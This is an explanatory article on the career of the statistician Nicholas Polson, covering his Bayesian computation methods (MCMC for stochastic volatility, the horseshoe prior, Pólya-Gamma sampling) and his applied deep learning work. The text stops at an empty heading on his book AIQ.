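# Nick Polson's Career in Bayesian Statistics and Writing on Artificial Intelligence

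## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Nicholas Polson is a British statistician and the Robert Law, Jr. Professor of Econometrics and Statistics at Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. He works in Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as data arrive. Much of his research is on algorithms that make this updating feasible on a computer. Statisticians know him for methods that track the changing volatility of asset prices, and for the horseshoe prior and Pólya-Gamma sampling, two tools for data with many variables. He reached a wider public in 2018 with *AIQ*, a popular book on artificial intelligence written with James Scott, and again on 26 August 2026, when Economist Writing Every Day published the economist Jeremy Horpedahl's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)*. The article drew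 attention to his output of working papers, which are made public before, or without, peer review.

### Degrees and posts

Polson studied mathematics at Worcester College, Oxford, according to the author biography from Penguin, a publisher of *AIQ*. *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行* (李 and 安, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site ScienceNet that draws on Booth's website, describes the degree as a master's with first-class honours from 1984. Oxford gives its B.A. holders an M.A. some years later without further study, so 1984 is most likely the year Polson finished as an undergraduate.

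Polson's doctorate is the best-documented step in his career because the thesis is online. He submitted *Bayesian Perspectives on Statistical Modelling* (Polson, 1988) to the University of Nottingham in October 1988 and thanked his supervisor, Professor A. F. M. (Adrian) Smith, who later became president of the Royal Statistical Society and vice-chancellor of the University of London. Dennis Lindley, who had supervised Smith, told Statistics Views that Smith was "the brightest student I've ever had". The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Adrian Frederick Melhuish Smith* also lists Polson among Smith's students, under Nottingham and 1988. Academic Influence's *Nicholas Polson* wrongly lists his master's and PhD as from Chicago, although a passage copied from an encyclopedia further down the same profile gives the correct universities.

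Polson was already teaching when he submitted his thesis. *Author Biographies*, a set of notes on Polson and two co-authors, lists him as a lecturer at Nottingham from 1987 to 1989 and a visiting assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University from 1989 to 1991. He joined the Chicago business school in 1991, according to 李 and 安.

The only evidence of a promotion after that is a garbled entry on an aggregator site, DeepAI's *Nicholas Polson*, which divides his early Chicago years into 1991–1995 and 1995–1998 and lists him as an assistant professor in the later period. The entry is too muddled to establish promotions in 1995 and 1998, though those dates would fit the usual American career path. Chicago Booth's *Teaching* lists Polson's Robert Law, Jr. chair without a date. Penguin's biography calls him only "Professor of Econometrics and Statistics", which doesn't help date the chair because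 short biographies often omit a chair's name.

### Bayes' rule and the trouble with computing it

Suppose one machine part in a hundred is faulty. A test flags 90% of the faulty parts and 5% of the sound ones. If the test flags a part, how likely is it to be faulty?

The prior, the probability of a fault before seeing the data, is 1%. Among 10,000 parts, 100 would be faulty, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also mistakenly flag 495 of the 9,900 sound parts. So 90 of the 585 flagged parts would be faulty, or about 15%. This is the posterior, the probability after seeing the data. It is far below 90% because sound parts are so much more common than faulty ones. If a second, independent test of the same kind also flags the part, the 15% becomes the new prior and the probability rises to about 77%.

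As a formula, the first step is

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0090 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

The number under the division sign, 0.0585, is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over the model's prior. Here it has two terms, because a part is either faulty or sound. A serious statistical model may have dozens or thousands of unknowns, each of which can take any value on a continuous scale, so the sum becomes an integral over every combination of values. Brute force quickly becomes impractical, because trying 100 values for each of only ten unknowns means 100 billion billion combinations.

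*Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) traces the difficulty of computing posterior probabilities to the essay by Thomas Bayes that Richard Price read to the Royal Society in December 1763. Bayes supposed a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and asked for the probability that this chance lies between two given values. With x successes in n trials, and every chance equally likely beforehand, the posterior for the chance θ is proportional to θ^x(1−θ)^(n−x). Bayes needed the area under part of that curve, which he could work out exactly only when the successes or the failures were few. Otherwise he settled for upper and lower bounds. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace approximated the curve with a normal (bell-shaped) one, which works well for large samples. Some convenient pairings of prior and model do have exact answers, but Martin and colleagues stress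 that these are exceptions. Typically the statistician knows the posterior only up to a constant, because finding the constant requires an integral that can't be solved exactly.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that draw a long chain of random samples from a posterior without needing the missing constant. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues at Los Alamos devised the first one in 1953 for a problem in physics. Their algorithm starts at some value of the unknown and proposes a small random move. If the posterior is higher at the new value, the chain moves there. If it is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new height to the old, and otherwise stays put and counts the current value again.

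In Bayes' problem with seven successes in ten trials, the posterior curve is about 1.83 times as high at θ = 0.6 as at θ = 0.5. The chain therefore always accepts a proposed move from 0.5 to 0.6, and accepts the reverse move about 55% of the time. Acceptance depends only on the ratio of the two heights, so the unknown constant cancels. In the long run the chain spends time at each value in proportion to the posterior, so the share of draws between two values estimates the probability that θ lies between them, which is what Bayes wanted to find.

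The drawbacks are that the answer is an estimate and that neighbouring draws resemble each other, so the chain has to run long enough to explore the distribution and lose the influence of its starting point. This was a constraint in 1953. Robert and Casella (2008), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, note that the Los Alamos team discarded 16 steps and kept between 48 and 64, which took four to five hours of machine time.

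The Gibbs sampler was the version that won over statisticians. It updates one unknown at a time by drawing from that unknown's distribution given the current values of all the others. Robert and Casella illustrate it with repeated measurements on several groups. The measurements scatter around their group's mean, the group means scatter around an overall mean, and the sizes of both kinds of scatter are unknown. The integrals over all the unknowns together are intractable. But with the usual priors, each unknown has a standard distribution when the others are held fixed, and a computer can sample from it directly. Researchers then found that they could often produce such standard distributions by adding a latent variable, which is a quantity that is never observed and must be inferred from the data. Pólya-Gamma sampling is a later example.

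### A student of Adrian Smith

Before the 1990s, Bayesian work was "largely confined to very simple models" (Roberts, 2023, *Milestones in Computational Statistics lecture*) and mostly relied on numerical integration. In *A conversation with Mike West* (2026), West, who took his doctorate at Nottingham in 1982, recalls "a good deal of frustration with the (in)ability to compute" in Smith's group there. The numerical methods available at the time aimed at high precision in one dimension.

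Polson's thesis comes from this earlier period. Its main subject is how to choose a prior and a model. Polson treats the choice as a decision problem, scores the options by expected utility, and examines how sensitive the conclusions are to the assumptions. The computing is "analytical and approximate", according to the abstract. In the introduction he calls tractability "paramount" in choosing a class of distributions, because the step from prior to posterior has to be feasible. MCMC loosened that requirement within two years. Other parts of the thesis remained relevant longer. One set of examples deals with scale mixtures of normal distributions, which build a heavy-tailed distribution by letting the spread of a normal distribution vary at random. The horseshoe prior uses the same construction.

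In June 1989, eight months after the date on the thesis, Smith gave a lecture at a workshop in Sherbrooke, Québec, that presented the Gibbs sampler as a general method. Robert and Casella attended and still remembered the shock. Carlin and Herring (2015), in *A Conversation with Alan Gelfand*, credit Alan Gelfand and Smith's 1990 paper with introducing the method to most statisticians, and Robert and Casella treat it as the real starting point for MCMC in mainstream statistics. W. K. Hastings had already generalised the Metropolis algorithm in 1970, and Stuart and Donald Geman had named the Gibbs sampler in a 1984 paper on image processing. Robert and Casella attribute the delay before statisticians adopted these methods to a lack of computing power, unfamiliarity with Markov chains and too little confidence that the methods would work in practice.

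Smith's supervision alone does not show that Polson contributed to any of this, since Smith has 42 doctoral students in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database, four of them with Nottingham degrees dated 1988. The program of a workshop on Bayesian simulation at Ohio State University in February 1991, which Robert and Casella reprint, is better evidence. Gelfand, Smith and Prem Goel organised the workshop. Smith chaired the opening session, in which Polson, then at Carnegie Mellon, gave the second talk, "On the Convergence of the Gibbs Sampler and Its Rate". In theory the sampler would eventually give the right answer, but users needed to know how long that would take. Polson returned to the question in an invited paper for the fifth of the Valencia meetings, a regular gathering of Bayesian statisticians.

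Bradley Carlin, also at Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote another talk on the first day of that program. In 1992 Carlin, Polson and David Stoffer published a Monte Carlo method for time series that do not follow the standard normal, linear model. The program also listed seven people already at the University of Chicago, which Polson joined that year, among them the econometrician Arnold Zellner.

### Collaborators

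At Chicago, Polson applied the new algorithms to financial data, and his early co-authors were financial econometricians. With Eric Jacquier and Peter Rossi he wrote "Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models" (1994), about prices whose variability changes over time and can't be observed directly. According to his Chicago Booth faculty profile, the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* later picked it as one of the most influential articles for its 20th-anniversary issue. He went on to work with Michael Johannes and Bjørn Eraker, including on a 2003 paper in the *Journal of Finance* about sudden jumps in prices and volatility. Johannes and Polson also wrote a handbook chapter on MCMC for finance, which the faculty profile dates to 2010 and the school's directory entry dates to 2004.

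From the late 2000s, Polson worked with Carlos Carvalho and James Scott on sparse data, in which most of the candidate effects are zero or close to it and the task is to find the few that are not. *Carlos M. Carvalho Vita* lists a postdoctoral post at Duke University from March 2006 and an assistant professorship at Chicago Booth from July 2007 to June 2010. Scott's CV shows that he took a doctorate at Duke in 2009, with a thesis on how to adjust when testing many hypotheses at once, and moved to the University of Texas at Austin that July. These dates suggest that Carvalho very likely knew Scott from Duke and connected him with Polson, who was Carvalho's colleague at Chicago. The three published their first paper on the horseshoe prior in 2009, while Carvalho was still there. Carvalho followed Scott to Texas in 2010. Polson and Scott later wrote the Pólya-Gamma paper, with Jesse Windle,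 and then *AIQ*.

Vadim Sokolov of George Mason University in Virginia is Polson's main co-author on deep learning, which means fitting models made of many layers of simple functions to data. Unlike Polson, Sokolov trained in computational mathematics. According to *Author Biographies*, he was a principal computational scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, and held a fellowship and a lectureship at the University of Chicago before moving to George Mason. He also helped to build Polaris, a simulator of urban travel that governments use to analyse transport networks. The two probably met at the University of Chicago, and their first topic was probably traffic, since one of their early joint papers applies deep learning to short-term traffic forecasts. The biographies again show an overlap but include no account of a meeting. The partnership has become the most productive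 of Polson's career by number of papers. 李 and 安 reported in September 2026 that Horpedahl had found Sokolov's name on more than 100 of that year's working papers.

### Teaching

Chicago Booth lists two courses under Polson's name, Business Statistics (41000) and Bayes, AI and Deep Learning (41913). The second shares its title with a textbook by Polson and Sokolov (2023), which they built from lecture notes for business students at Chicago and engineers at George Mason. The book covers probability and Bayesian inference first, then pattern-matching methods such as decision trees, and neural networks in its third and last part.

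The order reflects a view of the field that the preface explains with an example about umbrellas. In Polson and Sokolov's account, older AI worked with fixed rules, such as taking an umbrella if it is raining. A program with only this rule cannot infer anything about the weather from seeing an umbrella. Newer AI replaces the rule with the probability of an umbrella given rain, which a program can learn from data. If the program also has data on how often it rains and how often people carry umbrellas on dry days, it can calculate the probability of rain given an umbrella. The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the probability that a part is faulty given an alarm.

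## Statistical methods for finance and high-dimensional data

Polson's three best-known methods all depend on latent variables. Each starts from a model that is hard to compute with and adds an unobserved quantity for every observation or coefficient. With those quantities fixed, the difficult part of the problem involves only normal distributions, which a computer handles easily.

### Stochastic volatility

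Share prices go through calm and turbulent periods. People who price options or limit portfolio risk want to know how turbulent the market is now, but the data contain only returns. A single return is weak evidence because a return near zero can come from a calm day or from a turbulent day when the price ended near where it began.

Jacquier, Polson and Rossi (1994), in *Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models*, worked with a model of two equations:

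y_t = exp(h_t/2) ε_t

h_t = α + δh_{t−1} + σv_t

The return on day t is y_t, and h_t is the logarithm of that day's variance, so exp(h_t/2) is the standard deviation. If returns are in per cent, h_t = 0 means a standard deviation of 1% and h_t = 1.39 means 2%. The shocks ε_t and v_t are independent standard normal draws. A δ close to 1 makes high volatility persist, and σ controls how abruptly volatility changes. The variance has its own random shock, which makes the model more flexible but much harder to estimate than GARCH models, in which past returns determine today's variance exactly.

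The difficulty is the likelihood, the probability of the observed returns for given values of α, δ and σ. The returns depend on the whole path of volatility, which nobody has seen, so the calculation has to average over every possible path:

p(y | α, δ, σ) = ∫ … ∫ ∏ p(y_t | h_t) p(h_t | h_{t−1}, α, δ, σ) dh_1 … dh_T

Ten years of daily data give about 2,500 nested integrals. They have no exact formula because h_t enters the returns through an exponential. If it entered linearly, with normal noise, the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, could compute them exactly.

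Johannes and Polson (2002), in *MCMC Methods for Financial Econometrics*, explain the way out. Estimating the parameters would be easy if the volatilities were known, so MCMC treats the volatilities as further unknowns and samples them along with the parameters. The 1994 algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the path of h fixed. The second equation is then an ordinary regression of each day's h on the previous day's, and the computer draws α, δ and σ from a textbook posterior.
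2. Hold the parameters fixed and go through the days one at a time, drawing each h_t given its neighbours and that day's return.

The density for a single day in the second step is

p(h_t | everything else) ∝ exp(−h_t/2 − y_t²e^{−h_t}/2) × exp(−(h_t − μ_t)²/2s²).

The first factor depends on the day's return, and a large return favours a large h_t. The second pulls h_t towards μ_t, which depends on the values for the day before and the day after. With α = 0 and δ = 0.95, μ_t is almost exactly their average. The product of the two factors is not a standard distribution, so the algorithm proposes a value from a similar distribution and accepts or rejects it. Jacquier, Polson and Rossi (2003) report a rejection rate of about 20% in *Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models with Fat-tails and Correlated Errors*.

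After many rounds, the draws of α, δ and σ approximate their posterior, and the draws of h_t give an estimate of each day's volatility and its uncertainty. This avoids evaluating the integral, but each h_t is drawn with its two neighbours held fixed and can't move far in one step, so the chain explores the posterior slowly. Other researchers sped this up by drawing the whole volatility path at once, using a mixture of normal distributions to approximate the distribution of log ε_t². Jacquier and his co-authors kept their exact method, partly because the approximation did not extend to models in which the two shocks are correlated.

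The 1994 paper compared the new Bayesian estimates with those from two older methods on simulated data, where the true volatilities are known. The method of moments picks parameters that reproduce a few summary features of the returns, such as their variance, and ignores the rest of the data. Quasi-maximum likelihood takes logarithms of the squared returns, which gives the linear equation log y_t² = h_t + log ε_t², and then applies the Kalman filter as if log ε_t² were normal, although it is far from normal. The log square of a 1% return is 0, but that of a 0.01% return is −9.2, so days with tiny returns can distort the estimates badly. Jacquier, Polson and Rossi (2002) wrote in their summary, when the journal reprinted the paper, that the Bayesian estimates of both the parameters and the volatilities were better than those from either older method.

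The advantage probably came from using the full likelihood and had little to do with the prior. In a comment published alongside the original paper, Danielsson (1994) compared the method with simulated maximum likelihood, which approximates the same integral by simulation and needs no prior. The two methods gave very similar results on real and artificial data.

The algorithm already works by adding latent variables, so it is easy to extend with more. In their 2003 paper, Jacquier and colleagues added a second latent variable for each day, which multiplies only that day's variance. This is the scale mixture of normals from Polson's thesis, and it lets the model produce an occasional extreme return without a lasting rise in volatility. Their example is the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar on 23 September 1985. The basic model could explain that day's large move only by high volatility,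 which raised its forecasts for the following days. The extended model, fitted to data that included the quiet days that followed, attributed most of the move to a one-day shock. Its estimate of volatility on 23 September was higher when the data ended that day, because there was less evidence that the move was isolated.

They also allowed the shocks to returns and volatility to be correlated, and found overwhelming evidence of this correlation in every share index they tested. Falls in share prices tend to come with higher volatility than rises of the same size. In an index of US shares from 1962 to 1987, volatility was 22% higher in the ten days after an unusually bad return than after an unusually good one.

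### Jumps in prices and volatility

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 20%. A fall that large is almost impossible if a normal day has a standard deviation of 1%, and volatility that changes gradually can't rise fast enough to make it plausible. Adding a sudden jump to the return can explain that day but not the turbulent weeks that followed. A jump in volatility can explain those weeks, because volatility then falls slowly.

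Eraker, Johannes and Polson (2003), in *The Impact of Jumps in Volatility and Returns*, fitted models with both kinds of jump to the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, and found strong evidence for both. The times and sizes of the jumps are also latent, so the method estimates them too. They used these estimates to study the market stress of 1987, 1997 and 1998, and examined how jumps affect option prices.

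Bates (2019), in *How Crashes Develop*, used intraday prices of S&P 500 futures from 1983 to 2008 and found that price jumps were typically small. Short bursts of volatility, in which one spike makes another more likely, fitted the data better. Some of what looks like a single large jump in daily returns may therefore be a rapid series of smaller moves. This weakens the case for jumps in returns more than the case for sudden changes in volatility.

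### The horseshoe prior

Polson's later work with Carvalho and Scott deals with sparse data. Statisticians usually reduce noise by shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero. But pulling them hard enough to remove the noise can also make the estimates of the few real effects too small.

One Bayesian answer is to give every effect some probability of being exactly zero and average over all the combinations. With 50 candidates there are already more than a million billion combinations. Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2009), in *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe*, proposed a continuous prior that avoids the search, and *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (Carvalho, Polson and Scott, 2010) develops its theory. Each effect β_i has the prior

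β_i ~ N(0, λ_i²τ²), with λ_i ~ C⁺(0, 1).

C⁺ denotes the half-Cauchy distribution, whose density is highest at zero but has such a heavy tail that the distribution's average is infinite. The global scale τ sets the general level of shrinkage for all the effects, and each local scale λ_i can exempt a single effect from that shrinkage.

Suppose there is one observation y_i of each effect, with noise of variance 1, and τ = 1. For a given λ_i, the posterior mean of β_i is (1 − κ_i)y_i, where

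κ_i = 1/(1 + λ_i²)

is the share of the observation that the prior shrinks away. If λ_i = 0.1, it removes 99% of the observation. If λ_i = 10, it removes 1%. The half-Cauchy prior on λ_i implies a prior on κ_i that is high near 0, low in the middle and high again near 1, and the name comes from this horseshoe-shaped curve. A third of the probability lies below κ_i = 1/4 and another third above 3/4, so the prior favours leaving an effect nearly alone or nearly erasing it.

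In practice τ is unknown and has its own half-Cauchy prior, so the data determine how strict the shrinkage should be. Carvalho and his co-authors tested this by hiding ten signals of different strengths among growing amounts of noise. A signal of strength 3 kept 62% of its size among 100 noise observations, but only 3% among 10,000. The stricter shrinkage makes sense because 10,000 draws of noise will include about 27 that are at least 3 away from zero. A signal of strength 5, which noise almost never produces, still kept 88%.

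The computation uses another Gibbs sampler. When the scales are fixed, the effects have a normal posterior, so the sampler can alternate between drawing the effects and drawing the scales.

The natural comparison is with the lasso, a widely used method that penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the effects. With one observation per effect, the lasso estimates each effect by moving its observation towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 2, observations of 1, 3 and 10 give estimates of 0, 1 and 8. Removing more noise therefore also reduces the estimates of real effects. Under the horseshoe, this reduction tends to zero as the observation grows.

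The lasso estimate is also the peak of the posterior under a double-exponential prior. Carvalho and colleagues compared the horseshoe with the posterior mean under that prior and with an empirical Bayes method that mixes exact zeros with double-exponential effects, which they described as the gold standard for sparse problems. The table gives squared errors, where lower is better, on simulated data with heavy-tailed effects.

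| Method | 5% of effects nonzero | 20% nonzero | 50% nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 250 | 249 | 252 |
| Double-exponential prior | 171 | 237 | 247 |
| Empirical Bayes | 32 | 111 | 417 |
| Horseshoe | 32 | 94 | 178 |

The horseshoe prior no longer outperformed the double-exponential prior when half the effects were nonzero and few were extreme, the setting it was least designed for. Its error was 244, compared with 235 for the double-exponential prior.

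A test on real data used 86 weekly returns for 59 Vanguard mutual funds. Each method used the first 60 weeks to estimate how the funds move together, then filled in missing returns in the other 26. Compared with a much slower method that averages over many models, the squared error was 7% higher for the horseshoe, 25% and 112% higher for two versions of the lasso, and more than ten times as high for the estimate without shrinkage.

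One advantage of the lasso over the horseshoe is that it sets many effects to exactly zero, which gives the user a short list of variables. The horseshoe's posterior mean never sets an effect to exactly zero, but Carvalho and his co-authors preferred it because it predicts better. They suggested treating an effect as real if it keeps at least half its size after shrinkage. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017), a survey that Polson co-wrote, reports that both methods have strong theoretical guarantees for estimation, prediction and variable selection.

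A known weakness of the horseshoe is the other side of its main strength: it barely restrains large effects. This is harmless when the data pin those effects down, but sometimes they don't. If a medical test happens to separate every sick patient in a sample from every healthy one, the fit keeps improving as the estimated effect of the test grows, and the horseshoe's heavy tail does little to stop it. Statisticians later proposed the regularised horseshoe, which replaces the prior variance λ_i²τ² with

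c²λ_i²τ² / (c² + λ_i²τ²).

The variance stays close to its original value when λ_iτ is small, so noise is still shrunk nearly to zero, but it levels off at c² when λ_iτ is large. With c = 3, the prior standard deviation is at most 3, even for the largest effects.

### Pólya-Gamma augmentation

Logistic regression is the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient is sick. It adds up the influence of the variables to get the log odds, ψ = x′β, and converts them into a probability, e^ψ/(1 + e^ψ). That expression does not combine neatly with a normal prior on the coefficients β. In 1993, James Albert and Siddhartha Chib made a similar model, probit regression, easy to fit with a simple latent-variable method. Attempts to adapt their method to logistic regression needed either an approximation or several layers of latent variables.

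Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, found an exact method with a single layer. It rests on this identity:

(e^ψ)^a / (1 + e^ψ)^b = 2^{−b} e^{κψ} ∫ e^{−ωψ²/2} p(ω) dω, with κ = a − b/2.

The integral runs over positive values of ω, and p(ω) is the density of a new distribution, the Pólya-Gamma PG(b, 0). For one yes-or-no outcome, b = 1 and a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the left-hand side is the logistic probability of the observed outcome.

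The identity is easiest to follow for a yes outcome, which has logistic probability e^ψ/(1 + e^ψ). Dividing the top and bottom by e^{ψ/2} gives e^{ψ/2} / (2 cosh(ψ/2)), where cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^{−x}. Polson and his co-authors built the Pólya-Gamma distribution so that the average of e^{−ωψ²/2} over ω equals 1/cosh(ψ/2). At ψ = 2, the logistic probability is 0.881, which matches ½ × e × 0.648 on the other side of the identity.

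The gain comes from fixing ω instead of averaging over it. What remains is e^{κψ − ωψ²/2}, and because the exponent is quadratic in ψ, this is a normal curve with mean κ/ω and variance 1/ω. Each yes or no now acts like an ordinary noisy measurement of the log odds. With a normal prior on β, with mean m₀ and covariance matrix V₀, the sampler repeats two steps:

1. For each observation, draw ω_i from PG(n_i, x_i′β), where n_i is the number of trials (1 for a single yes or no).
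2. Draw β from a normal distribution with covariance V = (X′ΩX + V₀⁻¹)⁻¹ and mean V(X′κ + V₀⁻¹m₀).

X holds the explanatory variables, Ω is a diagonal matrix of the ω_i, and κ lists the values y_i − n_i/2, where y_i is the number of successes. The second step is an ordinary Bayesian regression in which observation i has weight ω_i. The average weight falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.10 at log odds of 5, where a yes is more than 99% likely.

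This approach requires an efficient way to sample from the Pólya-Gamma distribution, which looks difficult because the distribution is defined as an infinite sum of gamma variables. The paper gives an exact method that needs no tuning and accepts more than 99.9% of its proposals when n_i = 1. In 2013 Hee Min Choi and James Hobert proved that the resulting Markov chain converges at a uniform rate from any starting point, which justifies the error estimates for its averages.

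The speed advantage of Pólya-Gamma sampling depends on the alternative. *Fast Bayesian inference for large occupancy data sets, using the Polya-Gamma scheme* (2021), which applies the method to large ecological data sets, calls it orders of magnitude more efficient than standard Metropolis-Hastings algorithms. In benchmarks by Polson and colleagues, a carefully tuned Metropolis-Hastings sampler was slightly better in the simplest case, with plenty of data and no hierarchical structure. Pólya-Gamma sampling performed better in nearly all the more complex models. One exception was certain models of large counts, where the original Pólya-Gamma sampler had to add up many separate draws.

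Because the second step needs only a normal prior, the method can be used inside larger models. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection with Applications to Sleep Patterns* (2025) uses it in a model that sorts people into unobserved groups by how they sleep. The method also works with the horseshoe prior, which is normal once its scales are fixed. A single Gibbs sampler can draw the ω_i, the coefficients and the horseshoe scales in turn.

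### The Riemann hypothesis preprints

Infinite sums of gamma variables also appear in Polson's preprints on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. *Riemann Hypothesis* (Polson, 2018) argued that the conjecture is equivalent to the existence of a certain probability distribution of this type. Polson then claimed to construct the distribution by extending to 1/2 a formula that holds for values above 1, and concluded that the hypothesis is true. *On Hilbert's 8th Problem* (Polson, 2026), dated October, states that "No step here proves RH". It establishes distributions of the required type for values of 1 and above, and shows that having one at 1/2 is equivalent to the hypothesis, so the extension in the 2018 preprint was the step that needed a proof. *On Some Positivity Properties of the Riemann Ξ Function* (Sra, 2026),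 a November paper by a mathematician at the Technical University of Munich, credits Polson with a smaller result from this work. He answered a question that Bernard Roynette and Marc Yor raised in 2005, about whether a related probability distribution can be shown to exist without assuming the hypothesis. Another of their questions remains open, according to Sra.

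## The move into deep learning and the writing of AIQ

Polson's volatility models and the horseshoe prior estimate meaningful quantities, such as how turbulent the market was on a given day. A neural network can contain thousands of numbers that mean little individually, and people use it because it predicts well. Polson co-wrote a theoretical paper on deep learning with Brandon Willard and Massoud Heidari in 2015. Over the next two years, he applied neural networks to traffic, share portfolios and holiday bookings.

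A network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds an offset and applies a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. Without these functions, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which could only represent straight-line relationships. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples with known answers.

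### Traffic on Interstate 55

Polson and Sokolov had already studied this motorway into Chicago in a 2015 paper that combined Bayesian methods with an equation for the flow of vehicles. Such equations require counts of the cars joining and leaving the road, but the ramps usually have no sensors. A neural network can work from past speeds alone.

Polson and Sokolov (2016), in *Deep Learning for Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction*, used readings from 21 detectors along a 13-mile stretch of road. They forecast traffic speed 40 minutes ahead at a detector near the middle, training on 90 working days from 2013 and testing on another 90. Traffic is hard to forecast with a linear model because it can switch abruptly from free flow to a jam.

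They first smoothed the data with a median filter, which removes brief spikes but keeps sudden lasting changes. They then used the lasso to select the useful readings from 120 candidates, six from each of 20 detectors, and the network to model the nonlinear relationships among those readings. To choose the number and size of the layers, they tried 100,000 random designs at about two minutes each, or 138 days of computing. The table compares three models on the test days, all with the same filter and method of selecting readings.

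| Model | Variance explained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 85% | about 8.0 |
| Linear model | 83% | 8.78 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 82% | 9.12 |

Polson and Sokolov call the improvement over linear models significant, but the filter mattered more. Without it, the deep network explained only 75% of the variance, and its forecasts were worse than assuming the current speed would continue.

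The network was more useful on unusual days. On 10 October 2013, the Chicago Bears played at home at 7 p.m., and congestion began around 4 p.m. The deep network forecast that day's traffic better than the linear model. On a snowy day that December, its forecasts lagged behind events because traffic slowed in several places at once instead of spreading from one bottleneck. Polson and Sokolov suggested adding weather forecasts to the inputs. They also acknowledged that the network's errors still contained patterns it had not captured, and that it offered little explanation of its predictions.

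### Deep portfolios

In *Deep Learning in Finance* (2016), Heaton, Polson and Witte argued that financial data contain complex interactions that economic theory can't yet specify but deep learning could find. Three months later they applied the idea to choosing shares.

In Harry Markowitz's standard theory from 1952, an investor estimates each asset's expected return and how the assets move together, then trades off return against risk. These estimates are often poor guides to the future. Heaton, Polson and Witte (2016), in *Deep Portfolio Theory*, skipped them and trained a network directly on the investor's goal. They also compared the network's units to call options. A call option pays the amount by which a price exceeds a fixed level, and otherwise nothing, and a ReLU unit does the same calculation. Each unit is therefore like an option on a portfolio, and an investor could in principle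 buy that option.

Their main example tried to track IBB, a biotechnology share index, with only some of its stocks. It had four steps:

1. Encode the market by training a network to reproduce every stock's weekly returns after squeezing them through a layer of five units.
2. Calibrate a second network to combine a selection of stocks so that the result matches the index.
3. Validate both networks on later data, and use the errors to decide how heavily to penalise large weights.
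4. Verify the choice by plotting the error on the later data against the number of stocks.

Heaton and his co-authors also used the first step to select stocks. A stock that the network reproduces well mostly carries information it shares with the others, so a few such stocks are enough. They took the ten best-reproduced stocks and added a growing number of the worst-reproduced ones.

They then tried to beat the index by replacing every weekly return below −5% in the training target with +5%. This trained the network to find combinations of stocks that rise when the index falls sharply. The resulting portfolio did better than the index during the downturns of the validation period, though it followed its new target less closely than the original portfolio had followed the index. They concluded that the portfolio needed at least 40 stocks to be reliable.

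The evidence for the method is thin. The training data covered 2012 and 2013, and the data from January 2014 to April 2016 served both to choose the portfolio and to judge it, which left no separate period for a final test. The example also did not include a linear portfolio for comparison. The network had only one hidden layer, the design that did slightly worse than a linear model in the traffic study.

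### Penalties as priors

A large network can fit the noise in its training data as well as the pattern. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises

error on the data + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Polson and Sokolov (2017), in *Deep Learning*, explain this in Bayesian terms. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data by the prior, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

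−log p(w | data) = −log p(data | w) − log p(w) + constant.

The first term on the right is the error on the data. With a normal prior centred on zero, the second term is a constant plus a multiple of the squared weights. Minimising the penalised error therefore finds the peak of the posterior.

Suppose a network had a single weight w, and the data alone gave an estimate of 3 with a variance of 1. Training with a penalty of λw² would minimise (w − 3)²/2 + λw², which gives w = 3/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.5, so the penalty has again produced shrinkage. A statistician using a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 would get the same estimate. In general, the matching prior has variance 1/(2λ), so a heavier penalty corresponds to a stronger belief that the weights are small.

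By the same reasoning, dropout also acts as a prior. It switches off inputs at random during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. In a linear model where each input is kept with probability p, this adds, on average, a penalty proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared weights, scaled by the size of the inputs.

The link between penalties and priors was known before 2017. Heaton and his co-authors had included it in their first finance paper, and Polson and Sokolov trace Bayesian work on neural networks back to the 1980s. Polson and Sokolov aimed to bring deep learning and familiar statistical methods into one framework. They show, for example, that several older techniques for condensing many variables into a few are networks with very few layers.

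The correspondence is also limited, because ordinary training finds one peak of the posterior, while a full Bayesian analysis describes the whole distribution and so shows how uncertain a prediction is. Polson and Sokolov thought plain MCMC, the method behind much of Polson's earlier work, was too slow for a network's posterior, which has a huge number of dimensions and many peaks. They hoped that faster versions would follow.

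Polson and Sokolov tested their network on data from a public competition to predict where new Airbnb users would make their first booking, if they made one. The model ranked its five best guesses for each user and scored 1 if the correct answer came first, 0.63 if it came second, and less further down. The network averaged 0.835 on about 21,000 users not included in its training data. Boosted trees, an established method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.848, and Polson and Sokolov called the two comparable.

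Both scores look less impressive next to a simple baseline. In the test data, 59% of users made no booking and 29% booked in the United States, so giving everyone the same five guesses, with the most common first, would score about 0.81.

### AIQ

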